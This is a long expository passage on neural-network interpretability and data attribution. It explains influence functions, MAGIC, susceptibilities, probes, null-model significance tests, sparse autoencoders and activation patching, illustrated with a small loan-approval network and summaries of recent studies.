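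Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the proximal response, from the one people thought they were estimating. The proximal response is useful for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. Their defence also has some force against using continued training as a standard, since an unfinished network will change a great deal with more training whether or not anyone deletes an example. But Ruth wants to know whether a network trained without certain borrowers would have approved her, and she can't learn that from the proximal response.

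The first studies of large language models used the same standard. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) covered models with 810 million or more parameters, using an approximation called EK-FAC that treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces these with two tables of a million entries each and a correction of similar size. The study found that patterns of influence varied with model size. It validated its estimates against the proximal response, so its rankings show which texts the trained model is sensitive to, and are weaker evidence about which texts shaped it during training.

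### Comparing predictions with retrained networks

Most recent work uses a stricter test, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the network without each subset and record its loss on a test example. They also predict each loss from the influence estimates of the removed examples. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Because the score depends only on order, the four-number formula would get a perfect score for predicting the mean after each single deletion, even though its predictions always fall short.

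*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) greatly improved the scores by dropping the Hessian formula and differentiating through training instead. Each training step updates the weights using a batch of examples, and the whole calculation is smooth, so it has a derivative. The method works backwards from the final test loss through the training steps, calculating at each step how the final loss would have changed if an example in that batch had counted for slightly more. Adding up these contributions gives the exact influence function, even if the network hasn't reached a low point of the loss.

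Ilyas and Engstrom also changed what the method has to predict, by fixing the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Differences in either can make two networks trained on the same data differ, and no method can attribute that difference to the data. With both fixed, a repeated run gives an identical network, and only removing data can change it.

When they removed random 1 percent subsets of the training data, their method scored 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Their method scored 0.97 for that model, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap may arise because the earlier methods aim to predict the average over many random starts. However, a bank that has to explain a decision needs to know about the specific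 network it used.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (*Bergson*, 2026) obtained similar results with their own implementation. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, retrained it 400 times on subsets of this data, and averaged the scores over 50 test passages.

| Method | How it estimates influence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.983 |
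| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and treats each as uniform | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the final network and an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final network and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Random removals have small effects, but people usually want to know about the most influential data. Quirke and colleagues also tested removing such data, using a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from a collection of hazardous biology texts. They used MAGIC to score each token's influence on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random tenth. The high-scoring tokens therefore mattered to the model's performance, although the test doesn't show how accurate each score was.

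Ilyas and Engstrom report that the exact method takes three to five times as much computation for each test example as training the network. The method also needs the intermediate states of training. The developers of Llama and Qwen, for example, have not released these, so outsiders can trace only their own fine-tuning of these models. Many standard training procedures are also too erratic for the method, because a tiny change in the weight given to an example can alter the outcome unpredictably. Ilyas and Engstrom can often smooth a procedure by starting their analysis a few hundred steps into training, but the analysis then leaves out the data from the earlier steps.

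Their scores also fall as the share of data removed rises from 1 to 20 percent. Even an exact slope gives only a straight-line prediction, as in the four-number example, where the exact influence function still predicts 2.5.

### Facts that appear in many documents

Retraining a large model hundreds of times costs too much, so researchers also test whether attribution methods can find the documents from which a model learned a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on documents stating invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so any correct answer had to come from those documents. For the documents stating a given fact, they measured recall, the share that a method placed at the top of its ranking.

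When the number of documents stating the same fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. TRAK's recall also fell to nearly zero when Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions.

Part of this drop may not be an error. If 50 documents state the same fact, deleting one of them may change nothing, so a correct estimate of its influence would be close to zero. Likewise, when inputs were duplicated, removing either one and retraining made no difference. A document can be responsible for a fact in the sense that it states the fact and the model trained on it, even if the model would be the same without it.

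But Yu and colleagues also found a problem with the gradients. Language models usually train on the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of this loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). When p is 0.99, the factor (1 − p) is 0.01. The token that states a well-learned fact therefore has almost no gradient in the finished model, even if the model learned the fact from that token earlier in training. Averaging over the whole document then hides this small gradient.

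Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds gradient and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the recall of a simple gradient comparison from 0.01 to 1.00. The log-odds gradient also improved results by a factor of up to 4.9 on an older benchmark, in which researchers remove the highest-ranked documents and retrain the model. This result matters more than the gain in recall, because finding documents that mention a fact does not require access to the model. BM25, a search formula that counts shared words, did well throughout Yu and colleagues' tests because the invented names appear in both the questions and the documents. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed this overlap by consistently corrupting the labels, and the attribution methods then beat BM25.

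### Small changes to the weights

Influence functions usually estimate how a training example affects an output of the whole network. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how a change in the data affects one component of the network. The idea comes from physics, where researchers study a material's internal structure by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring the material's response, called its susceptibility. For a neural network, a small change in the data distribution replaces the magnetic field.

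The measure of the response comes from the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its best value is zero. If the loss is w², the values of w with a loss below ε form an interval of width 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4). The exponents 1/2 and 1/4 are the learning coefficients, and a lower one means that the weight can vary more without raising the loss much. In this theory, a network with a lower coefficient is simpler, even if it has just as many weights. The second derivative at zero is zero for both w⁴ and a completely flat loss, so the Hessian can't be used to tell them apart.

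To estimate the coefficient, researchers make many small random changes to the weights, choosing changes that raise the loss exponentially less often. The coefficient is then approximately

nβ × (average loss after the changes − loss of the trained network)

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampling avoids high losses. If researchers change only the weights of one component, they get a coefficient for that component.

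A susceptibility measures how this rise in loss responds when a small share of new data, such as computer code, replaces some of the original training distribution. Calculating it doesn't require retraining. For a component C, it equals

χ = −Cov(rise in loss from changing C, loss on new data − loss on original data)

where Cov is the covariance over the random changes. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why a covariance can replace retraining. If we move the estimate randomly and symmetrically around 4, values above 4 lower the loss on the 10 and values below 4 raise it. The covariance between the estimate and this loss is −6 times the variance of the random moves. Dividing by the variance and reversing the sign gives 6, the same slope as the influence function. Baker and colleagues point out that one form of the influence function is a special case of a susceptibility.

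### Recovering a known circuit

Baker and colleagues studied a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, including computer code, legal opinions and scientific papers, and calculated every head's susceptibility to each token. A negative value, relative to the head's average, means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely. They interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it works against that prediction.

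They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that account for the most variation in such a table. The first combination involved all the heads about equally and accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. It mostly separated the starts of words from their ends.

The second combination accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent, but it split the heads into two meaningful groups. One group contained exactly the five heads that earlier studies had identified as the model's induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. For example, if "Prior Art" has appeared once in a patent, the circuit helps predict "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. The third combination was less clear, but it partly matched heads that help close brackets.

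The match with the induction circuit is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the sign of each head were a coin toss, both layers would split this way about once in 16,000 attempts. Baker and colleagues also found the split in all four models they trained from different random starts. But they knew in advance which heads to look for, and someone without that knowledge might have ignored a pattern that accounts for less than 2 percent of the variance. Researchers in the earlier studies had identified the heads partly by switching components off (ablation). The susceptibilities for individual tokens correlated only very weakly with the effects of ablation, so the agreement about which heads belong together doesn't confirm the individual scores.

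Caution is also warranted because the random changes to the weights depend on settings whose effects are still poorly understood. Analysing a single snapshot of a model with 1.4 billion parameters cost about $5,000. Baker and colleagues don't expect principal component analysis alone to reveal interesting structure in larger models.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked the susceptibilities during training. Earlier work had divided the model's development into five stages. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, and in a later stage it formed the induction heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) explains why tokens may form clusters. If the same patterns in the data make two tokens likely, their susceptibilities should be similar.

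*Patterning* (2026) tests this more directly by changing the training data. It trained models with induction patterns removed, at their normal weight, or at two or four times that weight. When the patterns had more weight, the susceptibilities to them rose earlier and more steeply. This is evidence that the measurements track something the models learn from those patterns, although it comes from the same kind of tiny model.

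### Origins and steps

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of data attribution is explanation. Data attribution explains a network's history, which can also reveal differences between models that behave alike. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both recognised the same photograph of a fish. For one, the most influential training images had similar pixels to the photograph. For the other, a deep network, some of the most helpful images showed dogs. This difference would not be visible from the predictions for the photograph alone.

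But neither list of images shows how its classifier processes the photograph. Similarly, even a perfect ranking of training sums by influence would not reveal that the modular addition network uses Fourier transforms. Susceptibilities tell researchers more about a network's steps because they indicate which components respond to a pattern. They can show that five heads belong together and respond to repeated sequences, but researchers still have to examine the heads to learn what each one passes to the next.

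These methods show which training data are responsible for a behaviour, most reliably when researchers can differentiate through the training run and the change to the data is small. They also predict the effects of changing those data, but not the effects of changing an input such as an applicant's income. They don't show which inputs mattered for a decision or what steps the network carried out.

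## Finding structure in internal activations

Recording activations takes much less computation than measuring susceptibilities, which requires thousands of small changes to a network's weights. A researcher runs the network on a few hundred texts, stores the activations from a layer in a table with one row per text and one column per unit, and searches the table for patterns. Neuroscientists do much the same with recordings from brain tissue.

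The search doesn't change anything inside the network, so it can only provide observational evidence. In the loan network, this kind of evidence makes unit B look important, even though unit B has no effect on the scores.

### Correlations and principal components

The simplest search correlates each unit's activations with a property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive. Principal component analysis doesn't need any such labels. It looks for the weighted sum of the units that varies most across the inputs:

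choose w to maximise Var(w · a), with w₁² + w₂² + … = 1

Here a is the list of activations and w is the list of weights in the sum. Each later component is the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The method has no penalty, and the analyst chooses only how many components to keep.

For the four loan applicants, the first component is 0.79 × unit A + 0.61 × unit B. A researcher could replace both activations with this one number and keep 98 percent of their variance, but the number mixes the unit that determines the score with one that has no effect on it.

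The result also depends on the scale of the activations. If unit B recorded income in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, the first component would be 0.12 × unit A + 0.99 × unit B. It would consist almost entirely of unit B, even though the network multiplies that unit by zero and all the scores would stay the same. A component with little variance can also matter a great deal. Baker and colleagues found the induction circuit in a component that accounted for less than 2 percent of the variance.

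Searching many components can also produce false positives, as neuroscientists demonstrated in 2009 with a dead salmon. They put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signals predicted which emotional situations were shown. The analysis tested each of thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one test in 20 gives a positive result by chance.

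*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a copy of BERT that has random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and computed the principal components. They then correlated each component with whether the sentence was positive. Some of the correlations passed the 0.05 threshold, even though the network had never been trained. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive it.

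Correcting for multiple tests removes patterns that are due to chance, but not real patterns that have nothing to do with training, and probes often find these.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a property with two values, the usual choice is logistic regression:

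P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty of λ × (w₁² + w₂² + …) for large weights. The penalty matters because a layer may have thousands of units, and if there are more units than examples, a weighted sum can usually reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. For the same reason, researchers judge a probe by its accuracy on examples left out of training.

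High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the property. It doesn't show that the network uses that information, as unit B illustrates, or that the network computed it. The words of a review already reveal a lot about its sentiment. Even a network with random weights produces different activations for "superb" and "awful", and a probe can learn from its labels which activations go with positive reviews. A more flexible probe can itself do more of the computation needed to identify the property.

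### Comparing a trained network with random ones

One remedy is to use the null model from the randomisation test for saliency maps and run the same analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons* turns this comparison into a significance test. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its accuracy, then does the same for B random networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

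For example, if 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04, because the formula counts the trained network along with the B random ones. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 results, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5 percent of the time. This holds for any number of random networks, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

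This limit matters when a researcher tests every layer, because running many tests raises the same problem as in the dead salmon study. BERT's standard version has 12 layers. The Bonferroni correction, which is common and strict, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/12, or about 0.004. No layer's p-value can reach that threshold with 100 random networks, so a researcher would need at least 239.

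*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. The first kind predicts the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using the average activations of each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but the test couldn't distinguish any layer from the randomly reinitialised copies. The later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to those copies, so a larger or more sensitive experiment might detect a difference there.

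The second kind predicts the part of speech of each word, such as noun or verb, in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier work, and only those layers remained significantly better than the random networks. Their advantage over these networks was also much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common part of speech.

The third experiment repeated a well-known test of whether language models contain a map of the world. The researchers gave place names to Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters, and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They trained the probes with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights, and scored them by R², as in the tests of SPEX.

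A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, then passes the embeddings through a series of blocks. The random networks in this experiment kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the blocks. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained blocks raised R² slightly, and by the final layers it was about 25 standard deviations above the average for the random networks.

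The figure of 25 shows that chance can't explain the difference, but it doesn't mean the difference is large. Scores vary so little among random networks of this kind that even a modest improvement is many standard deviations above their average. Most of the map is already in the embeddings, so the final layer's score alone could make the blocks' contribution look larger than it is. The embeddings are also trained, so the model did learn where places are, but a comparison with this null model tests only what the blocks add.

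Researchers can test other things by changing the null model. They can give random weights to just one block, rotate a layer's activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a copy of the network from partway through training. Several of these take no more computation than running the network once, so the test is practical even for large models.

### Why failing the test isn't proof of absence

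BERT's probes did predict sentiment in the first experiment, so the result doesn't show that BERT has no information about it. The test measures how much better the trained network does than random ones, and this difference can be zero because random networks preserve the information so well.

A trained network can even do worse on this test than a random one while carrying out exactly the computation in question. The loan network computes income − 2 × debt and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose a copy with random weights happens to have these units:

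- Unit A = max(0, income + debt)
- Unit B = 2 × income + debt

Since incomes and debts are never negative, the kink in unit A has no effect. A linear probe can recover income − 2 × debt exactly, as 3 × unit B − 5 × unit A, even though this network never computes that quantity. For Ruth, this is 3 × 10.5 − 5 × 6.5 = −1, which is correct. No linear probe can do this for all applicants in the trained network, because that network's unit A is zero for everyone with a negative result.

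The reverse error can occur when a trained network beats the random ones because it represents a property better, even though its output doesn't depend on that property. Either result is evidence about how training changed the information in a layer. To learn whether the network uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher thought to label. Principal component analysis doesn't need labels, but it can find at most 2,000 components in a layer with 2,000 units. Many researchers think that networks represent far more features than this. Under the superposition hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and a network can represent more features than it has units because only a few are active at once.

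A layer with two units could represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. If only one feature is active at a time and all three are equally common and equally strong, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, so it can't find the features, although a plot of the activations would show them immediately.

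Sparse coding, which describes data with a few elements from a large set, is older than today's networks. In 1996 and 1997, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to the patterns they do. Statisticians and engineers developed related methods for learning the set of elements, which they call a dictionary.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns such a dictionary from recorded activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. An encoder turns the activations x into a longer list z of non-negative numbers, and a decoder uses z to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions:

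z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is called a latent, and each column of W_dec is that latent's direction. The list is typically 16 to 64 times as long as x. Training minimises

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most latents to zero. In the triangle example, the activation 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) needs only one latent, with the value 2. The penalty also shrinks that value. Minimising (2 − z)² + λz gives z = 2 − λ/2, which is 1.9 when λ is 0.2. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies TopK to a network trained on recordings of neural activity, bringing the method back to neuroscience.

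A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore show a language model some texts in which a latent is active and ask it to describe what the texts have in common. To score the description, they mark words in new texts and ask a language model to use the description to identify which marks are correct. They usually summarize the result with the AUC, the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

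### Dictionaries for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested these scores on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 sampled latents from each autoencoder. As a control, they replaced a trained model's embeddings with fresh random numbers every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

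In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower, so the test could still partly separate them from trained ones. The reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

A short calculation suggests why random networks do so well. If an input is a sparse sum of features, x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

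Wx = z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂) + …

The directions change, but the coefficients stay the same, so they are just as sparse. Language is sparse to begin with, because any given word is absent from most sentences. The calculation doesn't cover the nonlinearities between layers, but in small experiments with random networks that included them, the structure survived and sometimes became sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether large random networks mostly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

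They did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. For each latent, they used entropy to measure how widely its activity was spread over tokens. Entropy is zero if the latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the random networks, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. A latent that detects a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even though it reveals nothing that the network learned.

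These results therefore count against the scores more than against sparse autoencoders. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the new title attributes the problem to the metrics. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite a study of chess-playing networks in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A random network may have less ready-made structure to preserve in chess, because a useful concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, need not be rare in the input the way a particular word is.

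### Whether the latents help with a task

If sparse autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, their latents should make good inputs for a probe, especially when training examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used activations from the last token of each text in Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

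For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values, |w₁| + |w₂| + …, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and a regression on principal components.

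Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding sparse autoencoders to a practitioner's available methods would improve results on new data. They imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and uses the one that does best on validation data. Comparing the best of many autoencoders with a single competitor instead would have favoured the autoencoders.

With plenty of data, the practitioner would choose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would get slightly worse. The autoencoders also didn't meaningfully improve results when the researchers reduced the number of examples, made one class rare or mislabeled some examples. When the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, ordinary logistic regression generally did better. In one of those tests, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64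 on French ones, because it responded mainly to the English words rather than the concept.

Some of the automatic descriptions were also wrong. One latent distinguished places in Italy from other places with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Without the labelled data, a reader would have had no reason to doubt that description.

A latent for ungrammatical text revealed that many sentences in a standard grammar data set had the wrong label, and another revealed that machine-written texts in a second data set tended to end with a full stop. Logistic regression on the activations could also uncover both problems, so these two successes were less distinctive than they first appeared. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

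The choice of baseline also changed the results of another comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of tasks when both used only the last token. That share rose to 19.6 percent when the autoencoders used each latent's highest value over the whole text while the ordinary probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could also combine information from the whole text.

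This is strong evidence against using these autoencoders as a general replacement for probes, but weaker evidence about whether their features are faithful to the model. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage over an ordinary probe, so the lack of an advantage doesn't show that the features are wrong. The tasks also all came with labels, so they didn't test a dictionary's main attraction, which is that it can suggest features nobody has labelled.

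### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly, using artificial activations with known features. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations and checked whether the dictionaries contained the original directions.

When all the features were equally common, three kinds accounted for about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four kinds accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 percent of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

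A dictionary can therefore give good reconstructions without being the right one. TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable, at least in the easier case. But the researchers set the dictionary size and the number of active latents to the correct values, which nobody knows for a real language model.

For real activations, they used a different null model from Heap and colleagues. They kept the trained weights of the language model, Gemma-2-2B, and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed random. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. In a third, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The table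 compares the main results with those of fully trained autoencoders.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single latents and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less limited than the word "random" suggests. A direction that starts out perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in the layer studied, where Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations per token. This version can therefore learn a good deal about the features. The other two versions are stricter, but each still trains half of the autoencoder.

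Even so, if a score hardly changes when part of the autoencoder is kept at or near random values, it can't establish that the directions in a dictionary are the ones the model uses. The last row of the table is the most troubling because it comes from an intervention. Researchers changed latents to alter one fact in the model's output while leaving related facts alone, and the partly random autoencoders worked just as well as fully trained ones. Directions can therefore be good enough to steer a model without matching the units it computes with.

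None of these tools fully answers any of the four questions on its own. A probe can show that information about an input has reached a layer, but not whether that input matters to the output. To predict the effect of a change to the input or activations, researchers have to make the change. The tools also don't identify the training data responsible, although comparing a trained network with random ones can show that training improved a representation. They can suggest what information the steps of a computation use, such as a part of speech or a location, but not which operations the network performs on it.

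## Removing and replacing internal components

Ablation is the simplest way to test whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers switch off an internal component, or replace its activation, and see how the output changes.

In sensitivity analysis terms, the factors are now the network's internal parts. The researcher holds the weights and input fixed, changes one activation, and recomputes the later layers, much like a single step of the Morris method.

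In the loan network, the effect of replacing unit A's activation depends on the replacement value. The table shows the change in score.

| Applicant | Replace unit A with 0 | Replace it with its average, 2 | Replace it with Jack's value, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| Lena | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Jack | −6 | −4 | 0 |

Unit A determines every score, yet three of the nine replacements have no effect. This is the baseline problem of attribution methods, but inside the network. A component may also never be zero in ordinary runs, in which case the damage from setting it to zero reveals little about what it normally does.

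### One patching experiment

Activation patching takes the replacement value from another run of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, illustrate it with a task called greater-than. A language model reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should continue with a number above 73. The score is the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to earlier ones. To measure the effect of one attention head, a researcher would:

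1. Run the model on this clean prompt and record the score, say 0.8.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which 1901 replaces 1973, and save every activation. The sentence still makes sense, but almost any year can now follow.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the saved one, and let all later layers recompute. Suppose the score is now 0.5.
4. Subtract the clean score from the patched one. The head's effect is −0.3.

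The researcher then repeats this for other heads and other prompts. The calculation in step 4 comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. For a component e, a clean input x and a corrupted input x′, the effect is

S(e) = Y(x, with e as it would be under x′) − Y(x)

where Y is the score. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the same two prompts will get the same number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates this number from the claim that the mechanism is located in that component. The claim doesn't follow if another component could do the same job.

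### Assembling and scoring a circuit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that analysing features describes activations in isolation, but many behaviours depend on components working together across layers. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the source of a behaviour. Researchers can also describe networks in other ways. In the 1990s, for example, they described small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, as machines that move between a few states.

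To build a circuit, researchers first represent the network as a graph. In a language model, the nodes are usually attention heads and the blocks of units between them, and an edge connects two nodes if one uses the other's output. Researchers measure the effect of patching each edge, average it over many prompts, and keep the edges with the largest effects. To test the circuit, they patch all the edges outside it and compare the model's answers with those of the intact model. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the answers differ.

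Researchers in this field often call a close match "faithfulness", although it is only a match between outputs.

Exact patching takes two runs for each edge and prompt, so most large studies estimate the effects instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the score at the clean input. In the loan network, let Ruth be the clean input and Lena the corrupted one. The income on the edge into unit A rises from 4 to 6, but the slope for Ruth is zero, so the estimate is zero. Making the change gives max(0, 6 − 2 × 2.5) = 1. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. The average slope between 4 and 6 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

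### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons* includes a network small enough to show what the usual test of a circuit leaves undecided. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

There are four possible circuits: no nodes, {A}, {B}, and {A, B}. To test one, we set the nodes outside it to zero. Without any nodes, the output is always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. With only A, the output equals A and therefore X, so the circuit is never wrong. The same is true of {B}, and {A, B} is the whole network, so three of the four circuits have an error of zero.

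Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only complete description of the network, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other general preference can break the tie, because swapping the names A and B leaves the network unchanged.

More experiments can settle the question, because each circuit predicts what happens when someone sets a node's value by hand. A circuit that leaves out a node predicts that setting that node's value has no effect.

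| Experiment | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, nothing changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, nothing changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 1 rules out the circuit {B}, and setting B to 1 rules out {A}. Adding experiments can only shrink the set of circuits that fit perfectly. But we could choose these two experiments because we already knew where the two pathways were. In a large network, where a backup may work only on some inputs, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidate circuits.

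The example also shows why removing one component at a time is misleading. If X is 1, setting only one of A and B to zero leaves the output at 1 because the other is still active. Someone who ranked the nodes by these effects would conclude that neither matters.

Many patching studies do the opposite and restore one clean activation in a corrupted run. Let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0. Restoring A alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so A now gets full credit. If the output were A AND B instead, corrupting either node would change the output, but restoring only one would not.

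A Sobol analysis avoids the false zeros. If we set A and B independently to 0 or 1 with equal probability, each has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3, and the remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction. But half of these runs give A and B different values, which never happens in ordinary use. Analysts face the same trade-off when a network's inputs depend on each other.

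### Backups that start working after the damage

Real language models have redundant parts too. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". When they switched off the heads that copy the correct name, other heads took over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training and so might be expected to produce backups.

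Such self-repair differs from the two-pathway network, where B does the same thing whether or not A is working. Suppose instead that B = X AND NOT A. In ordinary runs, B is always zero, so a researcher who only watched the network would see no activity there. If the researcher ablates A, B starts to copy the input and the output doesn't change.

The usual circuit test fails here because it gives a perfect score to a pathway that the intact network never uses. To test {B}, we set A to zero, which activates B, and the circuit then gives the right output every time.

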